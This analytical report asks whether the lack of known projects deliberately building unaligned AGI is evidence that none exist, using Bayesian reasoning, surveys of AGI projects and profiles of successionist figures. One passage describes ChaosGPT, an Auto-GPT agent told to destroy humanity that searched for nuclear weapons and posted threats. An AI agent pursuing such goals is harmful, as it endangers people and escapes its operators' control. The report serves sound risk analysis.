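# Whether the absence of known projects aiming at unaligned AGI is evidence that none exist

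## The question, its terms and how silence counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The companies trying to build one say they want it to benefit people and stay under human control. A small number of writers and technologists instead think AI should replace humanity, or may rightly do so, even if humans die out, a view usually called successionism. But the public knows of no serious project building AGI for that purpose.

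People draw opposite conclusions from the absence of known projects aiming at unaligned AGI. Some say the fear that someone will build it deliberately is unfounded, because after years of public argument about AI nobody can point to anyone doing so. Others say the silence isn't evidence, because people who meant to replace humanity would be unlikely to announce it. Both views depend on an unstated guess about how likely outsiders would be to know about such a project if it existed. The silence is close to proof that no project exists if outsiders would almost certainly know about one, and very weak evidence if they would almost never know. Even then, it gives no reason to think that someone is building anything.

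### What builders want and what they get

Researchers usually call an AI system unaligned when its goals differ from those its makers, or people in general, want it to have. This report is about deliberate builders, so it uses a narrower definition based on intent. An unaligned AGI here is one whose builders intend it neither to serve human interests nor to answer to human control. This excludes a state that builds an AGI to attack its neighbours, however much harm the project does, because the state wants the AGI to obey it. It also excludes an idealist who wants to build an AGI that nobody can switch off but that looks after people well.

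A dedicated project is an organised effort whose purpose is to build unaligned AGI. A project does not count as dedicated merely because it is careless or hasty, or because it employs a successionist. For example, a company whose chief scientist privately hopes that machines will replace humanity does not qualify unless its work is directed towards that end. A known project is a dedicated project whose existence and aim are both public knowledge. This excludes a famous firm whose aim no outsider has guessed, and a project that an intelligence service has discovered but kept secret.

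A project's aim can differ from its outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) built with today's methods would be unaligned in the usual sense, whatever its makers want, because training shapes how a system behaves without letting its makers choose the goals it ends up with. If they are right, a company with excellent intentions endangers humanity about as much as a successionist one, and the number of dedicated projects makes little difference to the total danger. Who builds AGI matters more if ordinary engineering can keep it in line, because the builders' aims then largely determine the outcome. Even if no dedicated projects exist, the accident that Yudkowsky and Soares predict could still happen, and the silence about deliberate builders is no evidence against it.

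### Bayes' rule for silence

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Here the evidence is silence, meaning that there is no known project. Let p be the prior, the probability someone assigns to a dedicated project existing before considering whether the public knows of one. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the public would know of such a project by now if it existed.

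Silence can come about in two ways. Either a dedicated project exists and has stayed hidden, which has probability p(1 − d), or no dedicated project exists, which has probability 1 − p. In a world without a dedicated project the silence is certain, because a known project has to be a real one. The posterior, the probability after taking the silence into account, is the share of the hidden project in the total:

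posterior = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the prior is 10%, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Of 1,000 worlds like ours, 100 would then contain a dedicated project and 900 would not. If d is 0.9, the public knows of the project in 90 of the 100 and knows of none in the remaining 910 worlds. Only 10 of those 910 contain a project, so the absence of known projects lowers the probability from 10% to 1.1%. If d is 0.1, the project stays hidden in 90 worlds, and the probability falls only to 90 out of 990, or 9.1%.

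The calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For silence, this ratio is 1 − d. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If d is 0.9, the ratio is 0.1 and the odds fall to 1 to 90. If d is 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 and the odds fall only to 1 to 10.

The prior matters as much as d does. A person who starts at 50% and thinks that outsiders would spot a dedicated project nine times in ten ends at 9.1%. So does a person who starts at 10% and thinks that outsiders would spot one only once in ten. Because such different assumptions can produce the same answer, a final probability is hard to assess without the steps behind it.

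The detection probability, d, is the chance that outsiders notice the project multiplied by the chance that they recognise its aim once they have noticed it. If a project is so large that outsiders would notice it nine times in ten, but looks so much like any other AI company that they would then recognise its aim only one time in ten, d is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the silence lowers a prior of 10% only to 9.2%. If they would recognise its aim nine times in ten as well, d rises to 0.81 and the posterior drops to 2.1%.

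Because d is the product of two chances, it cannot be larger than the smaller one. Watching buildings and machines more closely therefore cannot make up for an aim that leaves no trace in either. People can easily overestimate d if they think only about how hard it would be to hide a data centre.

### A saying and what is wrong with it

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to rule out this reasoning. People often credit it to the astronomers Carl Sagan or Martin Rees, though the missionary William Wright used a version of it as early as 1888. Sagan used it against the appeal to ignorance, the fallacy of holding a claim true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, argued similarly about Iraq's missing weapons. The saying is sound as a warning about proof, since nobody has proved that there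 is no dedicated project and no length of silence will prove it.

As a claim about probability, the saying is false. Yudkowsky gives the reason in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). If seeing some piece of evidence would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then failing to see it must lower that probability, because the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. In the example with a prior of 10% and a d of 0.9, there is a 9% chance of learning about a dedicated project, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 91% chance of silence, which would lower it to 1.1%. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average to the original 10%. Anyone who would raise their estimate on news of a dedicated project must therefore lower it in the absence of such news, though possibly only slightly.

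The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks the saying is really about that last freedom. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), he argues that nobody should take it literally, and that the charitable reading is that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. He measures strength by the likelihood ratio, and notes that other measures would need other definitions. By this measure, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely we would be to find signs of the thing if it existed. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is almost as probable if the missing creature lived as if it never did, so the gap is very weak evidence that it never lived. A large drug trial that finds no harmful effects is fairly strong evidence that the drug is harmless, since a harmful drug would probably have hurt somebody in the trial.

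Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone trawls a lake with a wide-meshed net and catches only large fish. The catch does not show that the lake has no small fish, because the net would have let them through. When a method of observation could only have produced one result, that result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. A survey of AI companies' published mission statements would have the same problem if every dedicated project were certain to publish an ordinary one.

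The saying can also be defended as a claim about objective evidence. On this reading, absence is a problem because the likelihoods usually have no basis that everyone must accept. This point has some force for AGI. In a drug trial, the number of patients largely determines the chance of detecting a harm of a given size, but no comparable figure exists for secret AGI projects. Two informed people who share a prior of 10% could put d at 0.2 and 0.8, which would give them estimates of 8.2% and 2.2% respectively. They cannot use Bayes' rule to settle who is right, but they can use it to see that d is what they should argue about and that either value of d lowers the estimate.

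### Silence as proof of a plot

Some people have treated silence as a bad sign. The best-known example comes from the Second World War, and Yudkowsky takes it from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. On 21 February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified about Japanese Americans at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. When a questioner pointed out that they had so far committed no sabotage or espionage, Warren replied that this lack was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that a fifth column, a body of secret enemy agents, was holding back for an attack timed like Pearl Harbor. The United States interned Japanese Americans that year.

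Yudkowsky answers that a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but that an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. The absence was therefore evidence against a fifth column. Warren would surely have treated an act of sabotage as confirmation, so he could not also treat the lack of it as confirmation. One reader objected in the comments that both outcomes can have some probability if a fifth column exists. That is true, but it shows only that both are compatible with a fifth column. An outcome supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and an outcome and its opposite cannot both meet that condition.

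Other readers thought the essay was unfair to Warren. He may have started from a high prior, based on what Japan had the means and motive to do, and officials had secret intelligence about Japanese spying that nobody would have mentioned at a public hearing. He may also have had more than two hypotheses in mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official gives a 60% probability to no plot, 30% to loosely organised saboteurs who would have had an 80% chance of striking by now, and 10% to a disciplined fifth column that is certain to wait. After a winter without sabotage, Bayes' rule gives 79% to no plot, 8% to the loosely organised saboteurs and 13% to the disciplined column.

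The quiet winter has raised the probability of a patient conspiracy from 10% to 13%, but it has lowered the probability of any plot at all from 40% to 21%. Innocence is still six times as probable as a patient conspiracy, just as it was before the winter. The patient conspiracy has become more probable only because a clumsy one has become less so.

A perfectly concealed AGI project is like the disciplined column. Silence makes clumsy projects less probable, so well-hidden ones make up a larger share of the remaining probability that a project exists. If a dedicated project does exist, it is probably a secretive one, but the silence doesn't make it more likely that one exists.

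Silence raises the probability of a hidden project only if silence is more likely when the project exists than when it does not. If silence means strictly that no project is known, it can never raise the probability that some dedicated project exists, because silence is already certain if there is no such project.

Looser kinds of silence, such as a lack of rumours, can in principle be weak evidence that a project exists, because rumours can also arise about nothing. Suppose that talk of a successionist laboratory would start up 5% of the time in a world that had none, and that a real laboratory would stifle talk so well that rumours would get out only 2% of the time. Quiet is then slightly more probable with the laboratory than without it, 98% against 95%, and a prior of 10% rises to 10.3%. Even this strong assumption raises the probability only slightly. Anyone who reads the quiet as sinister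 needs separate grounds for thinking that rumours are rarer when a project exists than when none does. They would also have to treat the appearance of a rumour as mildly reassuring, which few people who find the silence ominous would accept.

### When "I would have heard" is a good reason

Most people who dismiss the worry that somebody is deliberately building unaligned AGI do so because they think they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used this reasoning as the title of a chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), and he calls beliefs that rest on it coverage-supported. People rightly hold many such beliefs. A New Yorker who overhears a colleague claim that Canada has declared war on the United States can reject the claim without looking it up, because a war would have dominated the newspapers.

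*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper in the journal *Episteme*, sets out the conditions under which Goldberg thinks a belief of this kind amounts to knowledge, then describes a case in which they fail. There are five conditions, plus a proviso to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. There must be a source disposed to report on such matters. That source must reliably uncover and publicise them. Enough time must have passed for it to do so. The believer must not have come across a report. Finally, the believer must be in a position where a report would reach them if there were one.

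Two of these conditions are harder to meet for AGI. Reporters and researchers who would love to expose a dedicated project certainly exist, and anyone who follows the field closely would soon hear if they succeeded. It is much less clear that they would reliably uncover it. The time condition is also demanding, because a secret laboratory might take years to come to light, whereas a declaration of war is reported within the hour. Silence is therefore weaker evidence against a project that began last spring than against one that began in 2018.

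Inference from silence fails in the case of Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. He overhears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects this, partly because he thinks he would have read about it in a paper such as the *Detroit Free Press*. But the claim is true. Prejudice makes news organisations less likely to report such things, and the structure of an unjust society makes any reports less likely to reach people like Jim. Another reader justifiably infers from the silence of the *New York Times* that the Yankees have not moved their stadium to Connecticut. Newspapers can be reliable about baseball but not about policing, and a reader who does not know which subjects they underreport will feel equally sure of both inferences.

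This suggests that news coverage may be good at revealing AGI projects but poor at revealing their aims. Journalists are quick to report funding rounds, new data centres and the movements of famous researchers, all of which could help them notice a project. They have much less access to what a founder privately wants the machine to do. People used to thorough reporting on the AI industry can easily assume that it would reveal a project's aim too.

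Goldberg holds that a coverage-supported belief is justified only if the believer is sensitive to whether the conditions are likely to hold. Someone who is sure that no dedicated project exists because the newspapers have not mentioned one may therefore be right but lack good grounds for the belief. But under Bayes' rule, the thought "I would have heard" should still move the estimate by whatever amount d warrants, even where coverage is middling and the thought falls short of knowledge.

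### Looking and not looking

"Nobody has found a dedicated project" would be true whether many people had looked hard in the right places or nobody had looked at all. The mathematics of searching for lost objects distinguishes these cases. In May 1968 the American nuclear submarine *Scorpion* failed to return to Norfolk, Virginia. Naval officers were nearly certain that she had sunk off the East Coast, but an extensive search there found nothing. John Craven, a Navy deep-water expert, then organised a search far out in the Atlantic. The searchers divided the sea into squares and, drawing on interviews with experienced submarine commanders, gave each a probability of holding the wreck. They also gave each square a probability that a search there would find the wreck if it was there, which depended on the depth of the water. At the end of October the research ship *Mizar* located parts of the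 hull about 740 kilometres south-west of the Azores, under more than 3,000 metres of water.

A failed search changes a square's probability by the same rule as silence, with the chance of finding the wreck in place of d. If a square has a 40% chance of holding the wreck, and a search would find a wreck there three times in four, a failed search lowers the square's probability to 14%. The same failed search raises an unsearched square from 20% to 29%. If no ship had gone out, the chance of finding the wreck would have been zero everywhere, and every square would have kept its original probability however many months passed.

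A dedicated project could take several forms, such as a large company with a disguised purpose, a state programme, or a small group working with other people's models, and outsiders can see some of these better than others. If a thorough look at the big companies finds nothing, a dedicated project among them becomes less likely, and so does a dedicated project of any kind. Any project that does exist is then more likely to take a form that nobody has examined. But most of the probability removed from the big companies goes to there being no project at all, provided that this was already the likeliest possibility.

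A year without a discovery counts as another failed search only to the extent that it brought a fresh chance of discovery. If two searches each have a 50% chance of finding an existing project, and they fail for unrelated reasons, their combined d is 0.75 and a prior of 10% falls to 2.7%. If whatever defeats the first search would always defeat the second, d stays at 0.5 and the estimate at 5.3%, no matter how often the same people look in the same place.

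## Whether any such project is in fact known

Two lists of AGI projects exist, both from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank. They seem to be the closest thing to a published census. Most people who say that nobody is building unaligned AGI on purpose have never checked either list.

### Two counts of AGI projects

Seth Baum, the institute's director, made the first count in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar and followed up the results. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them in companies or universities. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort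 to simulate the brain.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) made the second count in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They used the same methods as the first survey, but also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and took suggestions from the first survey's readers. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. Of these projects, 33 were on Baum's list and 39 were new.

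The new ones are useful for more than their number. Twenty-four of them had already been at work in 2017, and the second search also turned up one project that had been active in 2017 and had since stopped. So there were at least 70 AGI projects in 2017, and Baum had found 45 of them. Few other figures show how well a public search detects AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues also sorted the projects by size, so the share that Baum found can be worked out for each size:

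| Size (approximate full-time staff) | Active in 2017, as known by 2020 | Found in 2017 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 5) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small to medium (5 to 15) | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Larger (over 30) | 6 | 6 | 100% |

These shares are upper limits because neither column includes projects that both searches missed. One person with a keyword search found nearly every project with more than about 15 staff but only about half of the smaller ones.

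Baum missed 25 projects. Nineteen were in public view in 2017 and he overlooked them, but the other six had no public presence that year, so he could not have listed them. Two men founded one of the six, Cognitive Science & Solutions, in 2015, but its website seems to have appeared only in 2018. Such silence need not be sinister, since start-ups often keep quiet while they work on a product. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more projects were probably active but not publicly visible in 2020.

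### What the projects said they wanted

Detecting a project that aims at unaligned AGI requires identifying its goal as well as finding it, and the surveys are weaker on goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed each project by what it said it would use its AGI for or what goals it said it would give the AGI. They accepted only explicit statements by the project or its members, giving most weight to its leaders, and a project could have several goals. Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and 26 wanted to advance knowledge or to achieve AGI for its own sake. Three named profit, three animal welfare and three the good of ecosystems. Five had goals that the researchers classed as transhumanist. The researchers could find no clear goal for 18 projects, a quarter of the total.

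No project stated a goal of replacing humans. The classification had no category for that goal, but it would have fallen under transhumanism, which covers AGI built to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. Three of the five transhumanist projects had goals far from replacing humans. AGI Laboratory, an American company, spoke of uplifting humanity and studied how people should treat sentient machines. Brain2Bot, a Nevada firm that ran from 2015 to 2019, wanted robots that had emotions and could be people's companions. SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services led by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, promised benefits to all people and all life, including robots.

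The other two are closer. NDEYSS was a set of programs that a pseudonymous programmer published on GitHub, with no institution behind it. Its description includes a hope for "an entire race of beings" living in virtual space or in robot bodies. It also includes a promise to copy human minds into computers so that people can live forever, which is evidence against an aim of getting rid of humans. Sigma, at the University of Southern California, was a more substantial project with funding from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Its declared aim was to develop a single design for a human-like mind that could run virtual humans and perhaps robots. In a 2013 interview, its leader, Paul Rosenbloom, said that he saw no long-term choice but to take the ethical high ground, even if that opened the possibility of humans being "eventually superseded". He was accepting a possible consequence of the project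 rather than describing its purpose.

Baum's first survey classed Sigma's goals as purely intellectual, although Rosenbloom, the project's leader, had spoken of humanity being superseded in an interview published four years earlier. The transhumanist label first appeared in the second survey. Whatever the reason for the change, his remark had no effect on the first classification.

Profit is a better test of how far we can trust stated goals. Forty-five of the 72 projects belonged at least partly to companies, but only three projects stated profit as a goal, and three others explicitly rejected it. Most of the rest were probably not hiding anything, since a company's wish for profit goes without saying. But if stated goals reveal a profit motive in so few companies, the lack of a stated successionist motive is little evidence that no project has one. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge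 that some projects might pursue selfish goals behind a responsible public front, and they suggest interviewing the people involved to learn more.

### What the counts could not see

The researchers searched mainly in English and used only published information, so they could easily have missed a project that worked in another language. They excluded secret military programmes from the study. Of the nine projects with known military connections, most did basic research, and none appeared to be part of a grand strategic plan, though the researchers note that such a plan would probably be classified.

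A larger gap is that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, was already too big a field in 2020 to survey project by project. OpenAI and DeepMind had stated that aim and were counted. But today's most capable systems come from deep learning, so one would now expect a dedicated project to use it. The survey's rule would have excluded such a project if it had described itself in 2020 as an ordinary machine-learning company.

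The survey is also old. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, three of the best-known companies now trying to build very advanced AI, were all founded in 2021 or later. Nobody seems to have repeated the count. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, includes a shorter list of companies that have explicitly said they intend to build AGI or superintelligence, along with what they say about their missions. OpenAI's mission, in both its older and its newer wording, is to benefit all of humanity. Aguirre would have every reason to publicise a company that declared the opposite aim, because he opposes the race to AGI and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. But his list includes only companies that have announced their plans to build AGI or superintelligence, so it would miss any project that kept such plans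 secret.

### The nearest cases

Outside the surveys, people who doubt that the record is empty usually point to a few individual cases.

ChaosGPT is the only known project that declared the aim outright. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT, a free program that makes a language model plan and carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one, and gave it five goals. The first was to destroy humanity, and the others included global dominance and immortality. The program, which ran on OpenAI's models, looked up powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, and its creator put recordings of the session on YouTube. The user wasn't building an AI, only typing instructions into a system that other people had trained and that OpenAI could cut off at any time. It was a stunt, and the public heard of it within days because its creator wanted an audience.

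Way of the Future was more serious in intent. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded it as a church in 2015. Its tax filings listed its purpose as the realisation, acceptance and worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", which was to include funding research towards creating one. Its website described a peaceful handover of the planet from people to people and machines together. An AI that people worship as a god and allow to run the world would not be under human control. But Levandowski hoped that it would look after people much as grown children look after respected parents, so he resembles the idealist whom the definition of unaligned AGI excludes. The church also had very little money and built no AI. He closed it at the end of 2020, gave its remaining funds of about $175,000 to a civil rights charity, and said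 in 2023 that he was reviving it. The founding papers were public from 2015, but journalists took about two years to notice them.

Hugo de Garis is the hardest case to dismiss. He is an Australian computer scientist who worked at a research institute in Kyoto in the 1990s, and later in Brussels, Utah and China, before retiring in 2010. His main project was a machine that evolved small neural networks directly in reprogrammable chips. He planned to join thousands of these networks into an artificial brain for a robot kitten, but the robot never got the brain he had planned. De Garis was also one of a small group of AGI researchers who call themselves cosmists and think AGI should serve the good of the cosmos as a whole. Fitzgerald and colleagues contrast him with Goertzel, another cosmist. Goertzel insists that existing humans should decide for themselves whether to continue in the new world,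 while de Garis suggested in 2005 that such a world may be worth creating even if it eliminated them.

De Garis, who openly thought that godlike machines might be worth human extinction, spent years building artificial brains with institutional money. Anyone who judges a project's purpose by its leader's hopes should probably say that there has been a known project, and that it ended in 2010. Under the stricter definition, a project's purpose is what it was organised to do, and his work does not qualify. His employers were paying for research on brain-like computing and robot control, and the hardware was nowhere near AGI.

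The current companies and institutes are easier to judge. Guillaume Verdon runs Extropic. He is a physicist who helped start the effective accelerationism movement and has written warmly about machines succeeding humans. The company designs chips that use the random fluctuations of electrons to draw samples from probability distributions, a common operation in AI, and says this will save energy. In 2025 it announced a prototype for outside developers to test. Its chips could help anyone who builds AI, whatever their aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not count chip projects at IBM and Intel as AGI projects, and by the same standard they would not have counted Extropic.

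Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that it might be acceptable for AI to supplant humanity. Landymore notes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton neither runs a big technology company nor designs its models. He does work on AGI, however. In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a small company that the games programmer John Carmack founded to build it. He also helped set up the Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit that supports basic research on machines that learn from their own experience. Fitzgerald and colleagues would probably have called the institute's goal intellectual. Of the people who lead or advise current projects, Sutton comes closest to combining successionist views with an attempt to build AGI. But neither organisation has declared that its purpose is to replace humanity, and Keen is Carmack's company rather than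 Sutton's.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is a more powerful example who gets less attention. He was running Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014. According to an account that Landymore repeats, Page argued at a party the next year that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. If the views of the person at the top determined a project's aim, DeepMind would have been a successionist project backed by one of the world's richest companies. But DeepMind's founders and staff set its research agenda, and Fitzgerald and colleagues classed its stated goal as humanitarian. Hardly anyone who knows DeepMind's work would describe it as an attempt to replace humanity.

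Of these cases, only ChaosGPT had the removal of humanity as its declared purpose, and it was never an AGI project. The premise that there is no known project, in the sense defined earlier, therefore holds. This is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because people with successionist sympathies have led, worked in and owned AGI research, and outsiders judged the projects' purposes mainly from what the projects published.

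### Who is looking

Many organisations monitor AI developers, but no government, institute or public register appears to track what developers ultimately want their systems for. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, records the companies' revenue, funding, staff, computing power and main models. This data would help to show that a large project exists, but not what its founders want. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test what models can do, and the laws that make developers report to governments mainly cover large models, safety procedures and accidents.

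The Future of Life Institute's regular index, which grades leading AI companies on safety, comes closest to a survey of developers' aims. One part of it, *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), describes each company's philosophy and its strategy for keeping advanced AI safe, based partly on a questionnaire that the companies answer themselves. The entry on OpenAI, for instance, records a change in how the company says it views AGI, as well as its warnings against training methods that might teach a model to disguise its reasoning. The index is useful for comparing what the companies promise, but it covers companies that are already well known, and a company with a successionist aim could give the same answers as everyone else or leave the questionnaire blank.

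Corporate paperwork is not much more informative. An American charity has to tell the tax authorities its purpose, which is partly why reporters could find records of Levandowski's church. But an ordinary company registered in Delaware, as many American start-ups are, can give its purpose as any lawful business.

Fitzgerald and colleagues cite three authors who proposed, between 2007 and 2015, that governments set up worldwide surveillance to find secret rogue AGI projects. Goertzel suggested giving this job to a limited AGI. No government is publicly known to have set up such surveillance.

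The search behind the phrase "none known" has therefore been very uneven. A builder who announced the aim would soon be famous, because journalists and campaigners would easily find the story. Researchers have searched properly for large organisations that describe themselves as AGI projects. They seem to have found nearly all of those active in 2017, but they took the organisations' stated goals more or less at face value. A handful of people working quietly with other people's models would have had a fair chance of escaping both surveys, and nobody seems to have looked for them systematically since 2020.

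## Whether people who want AI to replace humanity would hide what they build

The absence of known projects is weaker evidence if people building an unaligned AGI would keep quiet about it. Some people who want AI to replace humanity, or would accept it, say so openly, while others say so only in private. This gives some idea of how a builder might behave.

### What successionists say in public

The view that AI should replace humanity has been in print for decades. In 1989 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he was cheerful about his conclusion that humanity had less than a hundred years left, and he offered ideas for hastening its end. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who opposes the view, quotes him in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Publishing the view evidently did not end Moravec's career, since Torres places him at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute decades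 later.

Richard Sutton argues that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it, even though AI might displace them from existence. He was more guarded in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which Landymore summarises. There he compared creating AI to having children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He thought humanity's end would be acceptable if people really were holding the universe back. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that once humans can make artificial creatures with better lives than their own, they should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those creatures.

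Guillaume Verdon has written that effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate". When someone asked him in 2022 whether the consciousness he wanted to preserve could be non-human, he said yes, and added that he was personally working on moving it into inorganic matter. But the movement has also said in its newsletter that it loves humans and does not want to get rid of them. Torres suspects that such statements are marketing. They could equally come from members who disagree with Verdon, since e/acc is a loose online movement with no agreed doctrine.

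Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the most active organiser. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He gives talks and newspaper interviews about this and holds events to discuss it.

Larry Page, the most powerful of these men, seems never to have published his view, and the public knows it only because other guests at the 2015 party repeated it. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page argued the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. Page also accused Elon Musk, who disagreed, of "speciesism", meaning prejudice against minds made of silicon.

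### What they say in private

The best evidence that people hold the view without putting their names to it is Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025 she attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences, on condition that she quoted nobody by name except the keynote speakers. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said that AI systems learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

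He shared this opinion with a journalist but wanted his name kept out of it. Similarly, the organisers let a reporter describe the event but not identify most of the guests. Faggella invited another reporter to a similar gathering in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to an excerpt reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, he told the reporter beforehand that it was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AGI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

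Similarly, Verdon wrote under the name Beff Jezos until a *Forbes* article identified him in December 2023, so for a time the public did not know that the movement's leader also ran a chip company.

Not everyone at the symposium wanted AI to replace humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI should remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson, which suggests that even Faggella thinks their view is rare. Some guests wanted to merge with machines rather than be replaced by AI.

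Estimates of how many people hold this view are based on impressions. Samuel says it is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that only a small number of people hold it, but that they are in very influential positions. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, also does not think the view is common, though within three weeks of moving to San Francisco she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

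Nobody seems to have published a survey of a proper sample of AI researchers on whether human extinction might be acceptable if AI were superior. People on Reddit say that 10% of researchers think so, and TechIssuesToday, a small technology news site, repeats the figure without a source. Even if the figure were right, many of the researchers who could accept extinction would do nothing to bring it about.

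Loose definitions can also inflate the number of people said to want AI to replace humanity. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that much of Silicon Valley wants people to turn themselves into digital beings, and that biological humans would then die out. Torres therefore counts many AI leaders as favouring extinction, though few of them would accept the description. Even if Torres is right, these people need AI's help to transform themselves, so they want an AI that does what they ask and have no reason to build one that ignores human wishes.

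Teslo found that a different opinion was much more common in San Francisco. People there call it handoverism, the view that a benevolent AI should run the world and look after humanity. An employee of a big laboratory told her that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* describes a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that a similar view was common inside Anthropic. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the idea that he held it absurd. Handoverists want the AI to serve human interests, so an AGI built to their plan would not be unaligned as defined here, though an outsider who overheard them could easily mistake them for successionists.

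### The engineer who left xAI

People who want AI to replace humanity have a reason to keep quiet if others have suffered for saying so. Michael Druggan, an engineer at xAI, lost his job in 2025 and said on X that his posts there about AI philosophy were the reason. He belonged to what he called the worthy successor movement. When a user wrote that they would prefer their own child to live, Druggan answered that this was selfish. In a longer post, he imagined an AI with 10^100 times the moral significance of a human and argued that it would be extremely selfish of him to prevent it from existing, even if it threatened the people he cared about most.

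TechIssuesToday gives only Druggan's account of why he left xAI. He has since denied that he is against humans or wants them to die out, but he still says superintelligence is worth the risk. xAI may also have objected to the bad publicity as much as to his views. Five months earlier, another of its engineers, Benjamin De Kraker, had resigned after the company threatened to fire him unless he deleted a post that had nothing to do with human extinction. The post ranked one of xAI's unreleased models against competitors.

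As head of the company, Musk can speak more freely than its employees. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a bootloader being the small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the critic Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't write in the post that humans should disappear. But an employee who wrote the same thing might reasonably worry about his job, while Musk could publish it to millions of readers. Stigma probably silences junior staff more than founders, and founders decide what a project is for.

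### Reasons to hide and reasons to speak

None of these people has said that they are building an AGI to replace humanity. Announcing such a project would surely provoke a worse reaction than saying that succession would be acceptable, because the builders would be admitting that they intend to risk everyone else's lives without asking. Moravec's long career shows that a professor can hold the opinion safely, but it is little evidence of what would happen to a company that planned to act on it.

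Such a company would have trouble raising money. Investors in AI expect to sell its services, and a system that nobody controls would be hard to sell. Some investors are sympathetic. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has invested in Verdon's company and included "e/acc" in his social media biography. But Verdon's company makes chips that anyone could use, and Tan has said that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots. His investment shows that a founder with a reputation for successionism can still raise money, but not that anyone would fund an attempt to replace humanity.

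Announcing such a project would also prompt attempts to stop it. Governments, campaigners and ordinary AI companies disagree about much of AI policy, but they would all have a motive to shut down a laboratory that promised to replace humanity, including their own voters, members and customers. A builder who expected this opposition would consider secrecy necessary.

Successionists also have good reasons to speak openly. Most think they are right and want to persuade others, which is why they write manifestos and organise symposia. Someone who believes the successor will be humanity's greatest achievement may well want credit for building it.

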